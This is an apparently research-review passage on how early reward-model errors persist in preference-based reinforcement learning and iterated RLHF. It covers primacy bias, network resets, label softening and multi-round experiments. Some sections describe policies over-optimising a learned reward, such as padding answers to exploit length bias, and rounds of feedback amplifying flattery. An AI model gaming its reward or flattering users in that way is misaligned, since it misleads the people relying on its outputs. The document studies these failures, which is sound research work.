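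Standard initialization methods spread a network's starting weights evenly, but the plotted rewards were patchy, with peaks in arbitrary places that moved when the random seed changed. In one case the initial rewards happened to point towards the goal, and the agent did significantly better than in another case where they pointed elsewhere. Verma and Kambhampati note that training is supposed to correct such differences, but in practice it often didn't.

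The experiments suggest that the initial rewards bias the paths the agent takes and therefore the pairs the judge sees. Many early queries contained two almost identical paths, from which the reward model could learn very little.

Their remedy uses the unlabelled exploration at the start of PEBBLE. After 15 episodes, and before the judge answers its first query, they train the reward network to give the same score, such as 0.4, to every square the agent has visited. On the smaller grid, this produced higher returns than four standard ways of setting the weights, and its results varied less than those of three of the four.

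The exception was setting all the weights to zero, which gave consistent but poor results. The network probably couldn't learn from comparisons and so couldn't move away from its neutral first guess. With all weights at zero, no gradient passes back through the layers. The output bias can still be adjusted, but it adds the same amount to both paths and so doesn't affect the comparison.

This experiment comes closer to the intervention test than the others, since the runs share a task, a judge and an algorithm, and differ in the reward model's first estimates. But the averages cover only three runs, the grids are tiny, and a new seed may change the policy's starting weights and random moves as well as the reward network's starting weights. Verma and Kambhampati don't report whether the gap would have closed with more labels. Their remedy prevents a bad first estimate, so the results don't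 show how to recover from one.

The same technique could produce a much cleaner experiment. Researchers could train the reward network to give higher scores to squares near the goal in half of the runs and to squares far from it in the other half, rather than the same score to every square. The two groups would use matching seeds and otherwise identical settings. Researchers could then track the gap in true return between the groups as labels accumulate. If the gap persisted after the labels had corrected the reward network, they could swap in a new policy or clear the replay buffer to find out which was preserving the effect of the initial reward training.

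## Early training that persists in the networks themselves

Suppose a walker still shuffles after 500 labels because its first reward model scored shuffling too high. Its replay buffer may contain no strides, so nobody has compared a stride with a shuffle. More exploration would help in that case. Alternatively, the buffer may contain plenty of correctly labelled strides, but the walker's networks have trained on the early scores for so long that they no longer learn well from the new ones. Any remedy would then have to change the networks, because the data they need is already in the buffer.

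The effects of early training can persist in three kinds of network. The reward model may fit its first labels too closely, and the policy may give almost no probability to actions other than those it already favors. The third network, which links these two, is a *value function*, also called a *critic* or Q-function. It predicts the total discounted reward from taking an action and then following the policy. In PEBBLE, the policy learns to choose actions with high predicted value rather than training directly on the reward model's scores.

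A value function adjusts slowly to a corrected reward model because it learns partly from its own predictions. For action $a$ in state $s$, followed by action $a'$ in state $s'$, its training target is

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

Suppose the reward model scores each step of shuffling at 6, with $\gamma=0.99$. Shuffling forever is worth 6/0.01 = 600. New labels cut the score to 3, so the correct value becomes 300, but the next target is 3 + 0.99 × 600 = 597. Even if every update moved the estimate all the way to its target, the estimate would take 69 updates to fall to 450. If striding is worth 450, the walker keeps shuffling until then, although the reward model already ranks the two gaits correctly.

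This delay ends on its own if the value function can still fit its targets. Real networks move only part of the way toward their targets at each update, so the delay lasts longer than 69 updates, but the error keeps shrinking.

Neural networks can also make the error larger. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how errors in the reward model cause errors in the value function, which may also give unrealistically high values to actions missing from the replay buffer. Training uses those values to compute the targets for earlier states, so if the value function overrates a lunge that the walker has never tried, it will also overrate the crouch before it.

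### A robot that could not recover

The best-known evidence for the second route comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the robot receives the true reward throughout. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines *primacy bias* as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that harms later learning. The term comes from psychology, where it describes people's tendency to generalise from the first facts they hear and pay less attention to later ones.

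In the first experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to run. The standard algorithm updates its networks once per step. In the altered version, the robot collected 100 data points, and the program then updated the networks 100,000 times on those points alone before normal training resumed. After almost a million further steps, the robot still hadn't recovered.

The experiment's training setup is not one anybody would use for a robot in practice. The early data was sound, and the experiment changed only how heavily the networks trained on it. The experiment also doesn't show whether the lasting harm lies in the networks themselves or in the data they learn from later, because a robot that moves badly collects poor experience, which could be what holds it back.

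A second experiment separates the effect of the networks from the effect of the data. Nikishin and colleagues trained the robot with nine updates per step, and it performed badly. They then restarted the algorithm with new networks, using the failed robot's replay buffer as its initial experience. The new robot improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance, on average over ten runs.

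The failed robot had collected enough data for new networks to start learning well, but its own networks couldn't use it. If the old data had been the obstacle, the new robot should have struggled too. The new robot also gathered its own experience as it improved, so the old buffer may not have contained everything needed to run well.

In another task, an agent has to move a cart to swing a pole upright and earns a reward only when it succeeds. Nikishin and colleagues looked through the buffer of a run that was making no progress and found that the agent had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts, so the buffer again contained useful experience.

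Early data can have so much influence partly because of how replay buffers fill up. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the earliest transitions are available for longer, so the program samples them more often. If it makes one random draw per step for a million steps, it will draw a transition from step 1,000 about seven times on average, and one from step 500,000 about 0.7 times.

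Preference training adds a reward model, so the fresh-agent test needs more than one swap. These changes to copies of a stuck run would help to locate the cause:

| Change | What a recovery would suggest |
|---|---|
| New policy and value function, same reward model and buffer | The old policy or value function was holding the run back |
| New reward model trained on the same labels, with a new policy and value function | If the first change failed, the old reward model was at fault |
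| Same networks, with labelled clips of good striding added | The run lacked data |

### Discarding the networks and keeping the data

The fresh-agent experiment suggests that periodically resetting some or all of the network weights, while keeping the replay buffer, could help. In simulated control tasks where the agent observes positions and speeds, Nikishin and colleagues reset the whole policy and value function every 200,000 steps. In Atari games, they reset only the last of five layers, every 20,000 steps. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores, and the Atari scores are on a different scale from those in the other two rows.

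| Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| Simulated control from positions and speeds | 501 | 656 |
| Simulated control from camera images | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped most when the program made many updates per step. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled performance on simulated control tasks in which the program received positions and speeds as input. They brought no major benefit on a task that involved making a simulated cheetah run, where the ordinary algorithm already did well.

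Resets also corrected some value functions. In one task where the walker had to stand, the value estimates had grown far too large and showed no sign of coming back down after hundreds of thousands of steps. That is a much more serious failure than the slow decline from 600 to 300. With resets, the walker learned to stand almost perfectly.

Nikishin and colleagues found that resetting the networks helped even when they reused the original random seed, which restored the same starting weights. The resets must therefore have removed something the networks had acquired in training, rather than replacing unlucky starting weights.

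### Starting from yesterday's weights

A network's training history can also hurt its performance without any feedback loop. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained image classifiers on a random half of a dataset and then on the whole dataset. They compared this *warm start* with training a new network on the whole dataset, so both versions ended with the same data. The table shows how many unseen images each version classified correctly when trained with two common algorithms, SGD and Adam.

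| Classifier | Algorithm | New network | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image network | SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| Deep image network | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network | SGD | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Three-layer network | Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression | SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression | Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The deep networks fitted the training images equally well either way, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem. Logistic regression, a simple model with a single best solution, showed no significant damage.

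The first half of the data was a random sample of the whole, so it was not misleading, but a few passes through it were still enough to do damage. The gap was larger when the first round contained a smaller share of the data. When images arrived in batches of 1,000 and training continued from the previous weights each time, the gap widened as more data came in.

Preference training has the same structure, because labels arrive in batches and most reward models continue training from their previous weights. The walker's labels arrive in ten sessions of 50, so the first batch is a tenth of the final dataset. If every session makes the same number of random draws from all the labels so far, the program draws each label from the first session about 29 times as often as one from the last. Training a new network once on all 500 labels would use each label equally often.

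How much this harms reward models is uncertain. Ash and Adams studied classifiers trained on thousands of images, and they left out some standard techniques, such as lowering the learning rate during training. They found settings that let warm-started networks match networks trained from scratch. But the warm-started networks then took about as long to train, and their final weights correlated so little with their starting weights that the first round of training was in effect lost.

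A compromise that takes less compute, called *shrink and perturb*, multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 before each new round and adds a little random noise. Shrinking makes the network less confident but largely preserves its ranking of the possible answers. This closed the gap in several important cases, and the networks still trained faster than new ones. For the walker, this would weaken the effect of the reward model's early training without erasing everything it had learned.

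### What later research adds

Researchers now usually treat primacy bias as part of a wider problem, *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists three mechanisms from a 2023 study by Lyle and colleagues: some units output zero for every input and so stop learning, the weights grow very large, or the network's internal features become nearly identical. These don't always occur together. *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause remains unknown, which makes loss of plasticity hard to detect directly.

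A network that learns poorly doesn't by itself make the final policy depend on which labels came first. If two groups of walkers start with different labels and their reward models then lose plasticity equally, later labels will have less effect in both groups, so any difference the first labels made is more likely to remain. Heavy training on early data and errors in that data can therefore reinforce each other, but neither Nikishin and colleagues nor Ash and Adams varied the content of the early data to test this.

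In model-based reinforcement learning, the system also learns a simulator of its environment. *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* (2023) locates the primacy bias in that simulator and resets it instead of the policy or the value function. A reward model is similar because the policy learns from its output. If the reward model still fits the first labels too closely, a new policy trained on it will learn the same wrong behaviour.

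The most recent work suggests that early training often delays later learning for a long time but doesn't permanently prevent it. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that are rewarded when a program confirms that their answer is correct. In a small experiment, a network first learned to recognise handwritten digits from a dataset in which some digits were much more common than others. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. With enough of this training, the network learned the rare digits, but the more uneven the first dataset had been, the longer this took and the fewer of the network's weights changed.

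They attribute this to *lazy learning*, in which a network keeps the features it already has and only adjusts how it combines them. If $\theta_0$ are the weights at the start of reinforcement learning and $\theta$ the current ones, the output of a lazy network is roughly

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient on the right depends only on the old weights, so the network learns quickly where its old features are useful and slowly where they aren't. Nguyen and colleagues found that this approximation often also fit language models trained with reinforcement learning, and that the models' internal features had barely changed. The same might be true of a walker's reward model. If training on its first labels produced features that describe torso height in detail and leg movement poorly, it could need many more labels to learn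 to score strides.

In these experiments, the long training on rare digits that led to recovery also made the network worse at the common ones. A network that overcomes the effects of its early training may therefore also lose what that training got right. The results apply only partly to preference learning, because the early experience here was the training before reinforcement learning began, and the reward was always correct.

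### What relabelling repairs

In preference training, stored scores go out of date whenever the reward model changes, even if the networks learn well. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience. These algorithms handle a changing reward better but need much more experience. PEBBLE instead rescores its stored experience, as described earlier.

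In the shuffling example, relabelling changes the target for a stored step to 3 + 0.99 × 600 = 597, so the estimate starts to fall. With the old score, the target would be 6 + 0.99 × 600 = 600, and each stored shuffle would keep pulling the estimate back to its outdated value. The large gain from relabelling on Quadruped Walk, in the 1,400-label experiment described earlier, is consistent with this explanation. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to greater robustness when the reward model changes.

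Relabelling changes the reward term in the value function's training target, but not the term that comes from the value function's own predictions. The old predictions therefore persist until enough updates have replaced them. Relabelling also leaves the policy's weights unchanged. PEBBLE resets the value function once, after the exploration phase, so the values learned from the novelty reward don't carry over. It doesn't reset the value function again when the reward model changes later.

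The accuracy of the new scores also depends on the reward model. If the model has overfitted its first labels, relabelling applies the same mistake to the whole buffer, including experience collected long after those labels.

### Resetting the reward model

In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) combine resets with queries about current behaviour. Their method, PoLiCER, prioritises clips that the current policy is likely to produce, for much the same reason as QPA and DUO. But they warn that such queries can give guidance that is too local, so that the model overfits the early feedback and overestimates the value of some behaviour.

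Suppose the walker only shuffles during the first three sessions. From those 150 labels, the reward model learns fine distinctions between shuffles and nothing about other gaits. If it scores a slightly faster shuffle too highly, the policy moves towards that shuffle, and the next queries come from the same small region of behaviour. The reward model then trains more and more on similar clips and on few other kinds of behaviour.

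PoLiCER resets the reward estimator and its value function at times chosen based on the value function's outputs. Those outputs are a sensitive indicator of problems because small reward errors add up over future steps, as in the bound for RIME.

Resetting the reward model and the value function together also makes sense. If only the reward model were reset, the walker would keep following outdated values for a while. Resetting only the value function would lead it to relearn the same wrong values from the old reward model.

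PoLiCER outperformed existing methods on a range of walking and robot-arm tasks. That comparison covers the resets and the new query rule together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the resets. To test whether the resets remove early errors, researchers could give PoLiCER and a version without resets the same few wrong labels at the start, then compare how quickly each catches up with runs that began with correct labels.

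### Limiting overconfidence from the start

Designers can also try to keep the networks from fitting a few labels too closely. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) modifies both the reward model's training and the policy's. The change to the reward model's training is meant to stop the model from growing more confident about the same label as training continues.

STAR softens each label, so that the target probability is $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1. For a single comparison, the best-fitting difference in total reward is then finite:

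$$R_{\text{preferred}}-R_{\text{rejected}}=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ the gap stops growing at 4.6, and with $\varepsilon=0.1$ it stops at 2.2. A wrong label still pushes the reward model in the wrong direction, but training on it repeatedly can't widen the gap past these limits.

STAR trains a second, conservative value function that uses only actions in the replay buffer. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the actions this function rates highly, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit unrealistic values for untried actions.

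The table shows the results when Bai and colleagues removed each part. It reports return per episode for Cheetah Run and success rates for the two robot-arm tasks.

| Version | Cheetah Run | Window Open | Sweep Into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STAR | 713.5 | 65.0% | 81.2% |
| Without softened labels | 609.2 | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| Without the policy penalty | 579.7 | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Without either | 491.5 | 10.0% | 41.6% |

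On all three tasks, removing the policy penalty hurt performance more than removing the softened labels. Better reward learning alone therefore didn't solve the problem, which is consistent with errors also building up in the value function and policy.

Bai and colleagues also measured overestimation directly on Cheetah Run, by comparing the predicted values with the policy's true discounted return. Two earlier methods, SURF and MRN, overestimated by 32% and 25%, and STAR by 7%. These percentages need some caution because preference comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward. All the predicted values could therefore be too high without changing which behaviour is best. The measure also combines errors in the reward model with errors in the value function.

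More labels seem to reduce the overfitting. A small $\varepsilon$ tended to work best on tasks with 1,000 or 4,000 labels, while tasks with 100 labels benefited from a larger one. On Walker Walk, all the methods improved as the budget rose from 100 to 1,000 labels. This pattern suggests that the effect is temporary or limited to small label budgets, although each budget used separate runs and nobody tracked a particular early error through training.

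STAR's caution may also slow the discovery of better behaviour. In a small problem with a finite number of states and actions, its cautious values provably never exceed the true optimal values for the given reward, and they match them if the buffer covers every state and action. But if the buffer contains no strides, the value function has no evidence in favour of strides, and the penalty draws the policy towards the stored shuffles.

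### The price of starting again

Performance drops after a reset because the new networks begin with random weights. In Nikishin and colleagues' cheetah task, performance returned to its earlier level within a few thousand steps. If recovery takes 4,000 steps, a robot whose networks are reset every 200,000 steps spends 2% of its steps recovering. Resetting after each of the walker's feedback sessions, which are 20,000 steps apart, would raise that share to 20%.

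The drop can also affect the queries. If the judge sees only clips from the last ten episodes of 1,000 steps each, 4,000 steps of recovery would fill up to four of those episodes with stumbling. Delaying the next session until the policy has recovered would avoid wasting labels on this behavior. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the new networks on stored data for a while before using them to act, or blending the old policy with the new one. *AltNet* describes keeping several networks and resetting one at a time, so that the others can maintain performance.

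Retraining a small reward model on a few hundred labels takes little computation. Retraining takes much more when the network or the dataset is large, which is why Ash and Adams looked for an alternative to starting from scratch. Nikishin and colleagues' resets of policies and value functions needed no additional computation, because normal training continued with the new weights.

Reset networks need the old data to recover. Nikishin and colleagues' robots recovered quickly because the new networks could learn from everything the old ones had collected. When the researchers emptied the replay buffer too, performance suffered badly. A preference-based system also needs to keep its labels, including any wrong ones. If the only comparison between a stride and a shuffle is labeled incorrectly, a new reward model will learn the same error.

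If no comparisons involve strides, a new reward model can only score them by extrapolating from other movements. Zhu and colleagues argue that a reward model's reliability depends fundamentally on the coverage of the labelled data, which a reset does not change. A reset may still change the scores for strides, because they depend partly on the random starting weights. Suppose each new reward model has a 10% chance of scoring strides above shuffles. After ten independent resets, there is a 65% chance that at least one model has done so and given the walker an incentive to stride. If the networks generalise from shuffles in the same way every time, that chance could be close to zero, and the walker would need deliberate exploration to produce its first stride.

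## Repeated rounds of feedback on language models

Pretraining on a huge amount of text leads a language model to give some probability to a wide range of answers, so a few of its samples will usually be better than the rest. Judges can therefore compare good answers with bad ones from the first round. By contrast, a simulated walker may never take a stride by chance, even if its networks are reinitialized many times.

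Feedback on language models also arrives in fewer, larger batches. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers update the preference data and the reward model. The main study of how errors develop over repeated rounds is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025). They collect 1,000 comparisons before the policy first changes, 20 times as many as the walker's first 50. But the policy then trains for 6,000 steps against one frozen reward model, so it can exploit a mistake thoroughly before any judge sees the result.

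With a large batch of labels, random mistakes mostly average out, but systematic ones appear in every run. Suppose judges prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs because longer answers tend to contain more useful information. With 50 comparisons, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so chance could hide the pattern. With 1,000, the standard error is 1.5 points, and the reward model will probably learn to associate length with quality. The policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. Wolf and colleagues mention length bias as a commonly reported form of over-optimisation.

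### Four rounds with a simulated judge

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stands in for human judges. The policy has 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the gold model's judgments have 70 or 160 million. Most versions ran for four rounds with eight random seeds. Every 300 training steps, the researchers scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the learned and the gold reward models to see when one score rose while the other fell.

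Each round trains a new reward model from the same pretrained starting point. What the earlier rounds contribute depends on three choices:

| What carries over | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest batch only; all batches; an equal sample from each batch, with the total size fixed |
| Reward models | The latest only; the average score of all; the lowest score from any; a single model with averaged weights |
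| Policy | Restart from the base policy; start between the previous round's starting and final policies; continue from the last policy |

When the researchers kept all the comparisons and restarted the policy each round, the gap between learned and gold scores narrowed over successive rounds. Over-optimisation decreased, although some remained in the fourth round. Most methods gained little after the third round.

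The improvement was clearest for policies that had moved far from the base policy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and fell below zero. At that divergence, a policy writing an answer of the maximum length, 256 tokens (words or parts of words), gives each token about 2.2 times the probability that the base policy would, on a geometric average. By the fourth round, restarted policies kept a positive gold score even at such divergences, however the researchers combined the comparisons.

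Keeping every comparison worked best, partly because it gave the reward model 4,000 labels by the fourth round instead of 1,000. The equal sample removed this advantage by taking 250 labels from each of the four batches, and it still did slightly better than 1,000 new labels. If the first labels had been a major source of lasting error, discarding them should have helped.

Some of the first round's influence remains even after its labels are discarded, because the first reward model also shaped the policy that wrote the second batch of answers. Keeping old reward models preserves their errors more directly. If the first model scores a good answer 2 points too low and the next three score it correctly, the average of the four is still half a point too low. Taking the lowest score instead would preserve the full error permanently.

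In the experiments, however, these methods did no obvious harm. With small reward models, averaging scores or weights performed about as well as using the latest model alone. With larger ones, the average score and the lowest score improved substantially and came close to the results from keeping all comparisons.

### Continuing from an over-optimised policy

The choice of starting policy made the biggest difference to recovery. Let $\theta_k$ be the policy's weights at the start of round $k$ and $\Delta_k$ the change that training makes in that round. The intermediate option starts the next round at

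$$\theta_{k+1}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_k+\eta\,(\theta_k+\Delta_k)=\theta_k+\eta\,\Delta_k.$$

After $k$ rounds, this gives the base weights plus $\eta(\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_k)$. With $\eta=0.5$, half of the first round's change remains at the start of every later round, unless training has since reversed it. Setting $\eta$ to 0 restarts training from the base weights, and setting it to 1 continues from the last policy.

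| Start of each round | What happened by the fourth round |
|---|---|
| Base policy | Gold score improved with each round |
| Between the previous start and finish | Steady improvement on average, but the most over-optimised runs did not recover |
| Last policy | Over-optimised again in round two; average gold score never above zero in rounds three and four |

The continued runs and one set of restarted runs used the same rule for sampling old comparisons. Each round, judges labelled the latest answers and a new reward model learned from those labels, but only the restarted policies improved. Of these language-model experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing whether later feedback undoes early harm. It shows that an over-optimised policy can fail to recover within three further rounds, even though restarting from the base policy would have worked.

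The comparison doesn't show whether the policy's weights or its data caused the failure, since a damaged policy also generates the next batch of answers. Training the base policy with a reward model from a failed run would separate the two causes. Wolf and colleagues point to falling *entropy*, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are. After long optimisation, a policy with low entropy keeps giving similar answers, which leaves little for further training to improve.

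The experiment also doesn't show path dependence on particular early labels, because no group of runs received a different first batch. Four rounds are too few to distinguish a permanent effect from one that holds only within a limited budget. A proper intervention test looks feasible at this scale. One run takes about 35 hours on a single graphics processor and another 18 to score, so two groups of 50 runs would need about 5,300 hours.

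Larger reward models helped the intermediate option considerably, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that after more rounds it might match restarting. Restarting resembles the network resets in control tasks, except that the restored model can already write passable answers. It also discards whatever the policy had learned correctly, so the policy has to relearn it every round, which limits how far it can improve.

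### When the reference policy moves

The recovery guarantees described earlier assume a fixed reference policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) points out that in practice the KL penalty can instead apply to departures from the previous round's policy. Wolf and colleagues' intermediate option similarly penalizes departures from the round's starting point.

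A moving reference gives old reward models a lasting influence. If every round reaches the exact best policy for its reward model $r_k$, and that policy becomes the next reference, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{(r_1(x,y)+\dots+r_k(x,y))/\beta}.$$

With a fixed reference, only the latest reward $r_k$ appears in the exponent. Suppose the original policy gives a good answer and a bad answer equally often, and $\beta=1$. The first reward model wrongly scores the good answer 2 points lower than the bad one, and every later model correctly scores it 1 point higher.

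| Round | Good answer, fixed reference | Good answer, moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 73% | 50% |
| 4 | 73% | 73% |
| 8 | 73% | 99% |

The moving reference delays the correction by two rounds, then lets the policy go further in the right direction. The policy recovers only if the later reward models are correct, and they may not be if it produces the good answer too rarely for anyone to judge. Real policies also stop short of the exact solution, so the formula only roughly describes their behaviour.

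A fixed reference offers little protection if the penalty is very weak. Wolf and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001, so a KL divergence of 200 reduces the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. For rewards between 0 and 1, the theoretical lower bound on an answer's probability would be its reference probability multiplied by $e^{-10{,}000}$. The policy stays near its starting point in these experiments mainly because the number of training steps is limited.

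Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence guarantee from performative prediction, discussed earlier, generally doesn't cover their training loop.

### Errors that new batches leave in place

Later batches of preference data mostly improve the reward model on the kind of data they contain. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system that trains chat models on repeated batches of preferences. Between September and December 2024, the reward model's accuracy on one kind of comparison rose from 65.2% to 74.6%. Each new batch improved predictions for that batch but barely improved them for earlier ones, so some of the overall rise must come from training on data similar to the later test batches. More recent labels may therefore do little to correct an early error about answers that the current policy no longer gives.

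*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which a bias in the first reward model persisted through rounds two and three, weakened in round four and had mostly gone by round five, though answer quality also improved less. The length example suggests how such a delay could arise. After the first round, the policy writes only long answers, so both answers in every new pair are long and the judge's choice depends on their content. If each round adds the same number of comparisons, the original ones between short and long answers make up only a fifth of the data by round five. The new data dilutes the preference for length but doesn't contradict it, because no new pair lets the judge choose a good short answer over a padded one.

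If the judges themselves prefer long answers, further rounds of feedback could strengthen the bias. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes this as a plausible way for repeated preference training to amplify traits such as flattery or emotional warmth each round. This isn't path dependence if the judges' preferences stay constant, but users may also come to prefer what a model already does. An accident of early training could then change what later judges prefer, and their honest feedback would reinforce the accidental trait.

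Gauthier and colleagues show that retraining on a policy's own outputs can fail even with accurate feedback. In a small simulation, the policy had to find a peak in a ten-dimensional space. At each iteration, five new attempts received their true rewards, and a small reward network trained on the latest 50 attempts. The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. This also happened with other random seeds, and larger reward networks could substantially improve the result. These findings suggest that the failure came more from the reward network's limited capacity than from an unlucky start.

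### Accounting for the policy's effect on its data

Standard training treats the reward model as fixed while the policy improves. Gauthier and colleagues add a correction for how the policy's answers will change the reward model at its next update. A practical version estimates this change from the two most recent reward models. If the latest update lowered an answer's score from 5 to 4, the correction lowers it further, on the assumption that the answer is still overrated. If the update raised the score, the answer gets a bonus. This could help an underrated answer recover faster, if a judge has seen something similar.

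They tested the correction on a language model with a billion parameters, using 817 questions designed to test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The practical version beat standard training on 242 questions and lost on 201, with 374 ties. Another version won 440 to 256, but it also used the simulated judge when choosing which answers to train on. The first comparison is fairer and shows only a small advantage.

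Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, start from the same two-level problem as A-PARL. For language models, they use DPO's link between reward and probability to reduce it to a single objective. Let $F$ be the DPO loss on one pair with its sign reversed. The gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[F\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

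The first term is ordinary DPO. The second term changes how often the policy produces each pair. Ding and colleagues argue that this second term favours pairs whose answers are as different as possible, and so helps exploration.

It could also slow the correction of an early error. Suppose the policy's implicit reward puts one answer 3 points above another. $F$ is −0.05 if the judge agrees and −3.05 if the judge disagrees. The first term uses the disagreement to correct the ranking, but the second makes both answers rarer relative to pairs with a higher $F$, so the judge would see fewer of the comparisons that contradict the policy.

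SAIL's reported results are encouraging, but they don't test for path dependence from early reward model errors. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset won 39.1% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred answers. SAIL won 47.2% when an existing reward model labelled new answers, and 50.4% when the policy's own implicit rewards supplied the labels. Labels from the policy itself could repeat an early error instead of correcting it. Ding and colleagues left iterative DPO out of their main comparisons because of the resources it requires, so the figures don't show how much SAIL's extra term adds to repeated rounds of ordinary training.

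Some of the benefit of a new round may be possible without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to correct the reward model as the policy moves away from its starting answers, using only the existing comparisons. The policy reached a higher final reward than with standard training, which stagnated. However, such corrections cannot provide human judgments on kinds of answers that are missing from the data.

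### Does deliberate exploration help?

XPO, which uses an exploration bonus, avoids the exponentially long waits that online DPO can face in theory. Xie and colleagues also tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with three rounds of comparisons labelled by an AI judge. The baseline was iterative DPO with the same set-up but no bonus. Both methods kept the base model as the reference throughout. The table gives their scores on two tests of chat quality.

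| Round | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

XPO finished about two points ahead on both tests, but Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with another seed can change the score by three or four points. The difference may be due to chance. Iterative DPO's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 77.8% after the first round to 72.9% after the third, while XPO's went from 76.6% to 76.0%.

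The experiment also departs from XPO's theory, which guarantees results when one answer in each pair comes from the reference policy or another suitable source. Here both answers came from the current policy. The researchers halved the bonus in the second round and set it to zero in the third, so the two methods trained with the same objective in the last round. Any real difference at the end must therefore have come from the first two rounds, through the policies or the answers they produced. With many more seeds, this design could show whether early exploration has a lasting effect. But it wouldn't test recovery from an error, since both methods began with the same model and neither received misleading labels.

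### Narrowing with correct rewards

*EEPO* (2025) shows that a policy can narrow to one kind of answer even when the reward is right, so narrowing alone does not prove that the policy learned from a wrong reward model. The paper studies models that learn to solve maths problems, with a program that awards 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The standard method, GRPO, samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

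The entropy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell sharply within the first few training steps, despite a bonus meant to keep it high. The model's accuracy continued to rise on problems like those in training but fell on a separate competition. The proposed explanation is a self-reinforcing loop in which the model is rewarded when its most common method works and then uses that method even more. If a model uses one method 95% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight of its attempts at a problem will use it. In that case, a better method gets no reward because the model didn't try it.

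EEPO interrupts this loop halfway through each group of samples. When entropy is low, it makes a temporary copy of the model that is less likely to repeat the first four solutions, and draws the other four from that copy. The average score over four maths tests rose from 21.0% with GRPO to 26.1%. A larger entropy bonus, the best of four simpler ways to increase exploration, reached 23.9%. Some of the tests are small, and on one with 30 problems, the improvement from 3.3% to 6.7% means one more problem solved. Still, the average also rose for two other models, by 5.8 and 3.6 points.

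Less varied answers are weak evidence of an error in the reward model. A better check is to have the judge compare the policy's current answers with answers it no longer gives. If the reward model already predicts the judge's preferences, its ranking is right and the policy needs to sample more widely. Reward model errors and narrow sampling may both have affected the policies that Wolf and colleagues continued from round to round. The policies' over-optimisation shows that the early reward models were wrong, but low entropy could have kept the policies from improving even after the reward models got better.
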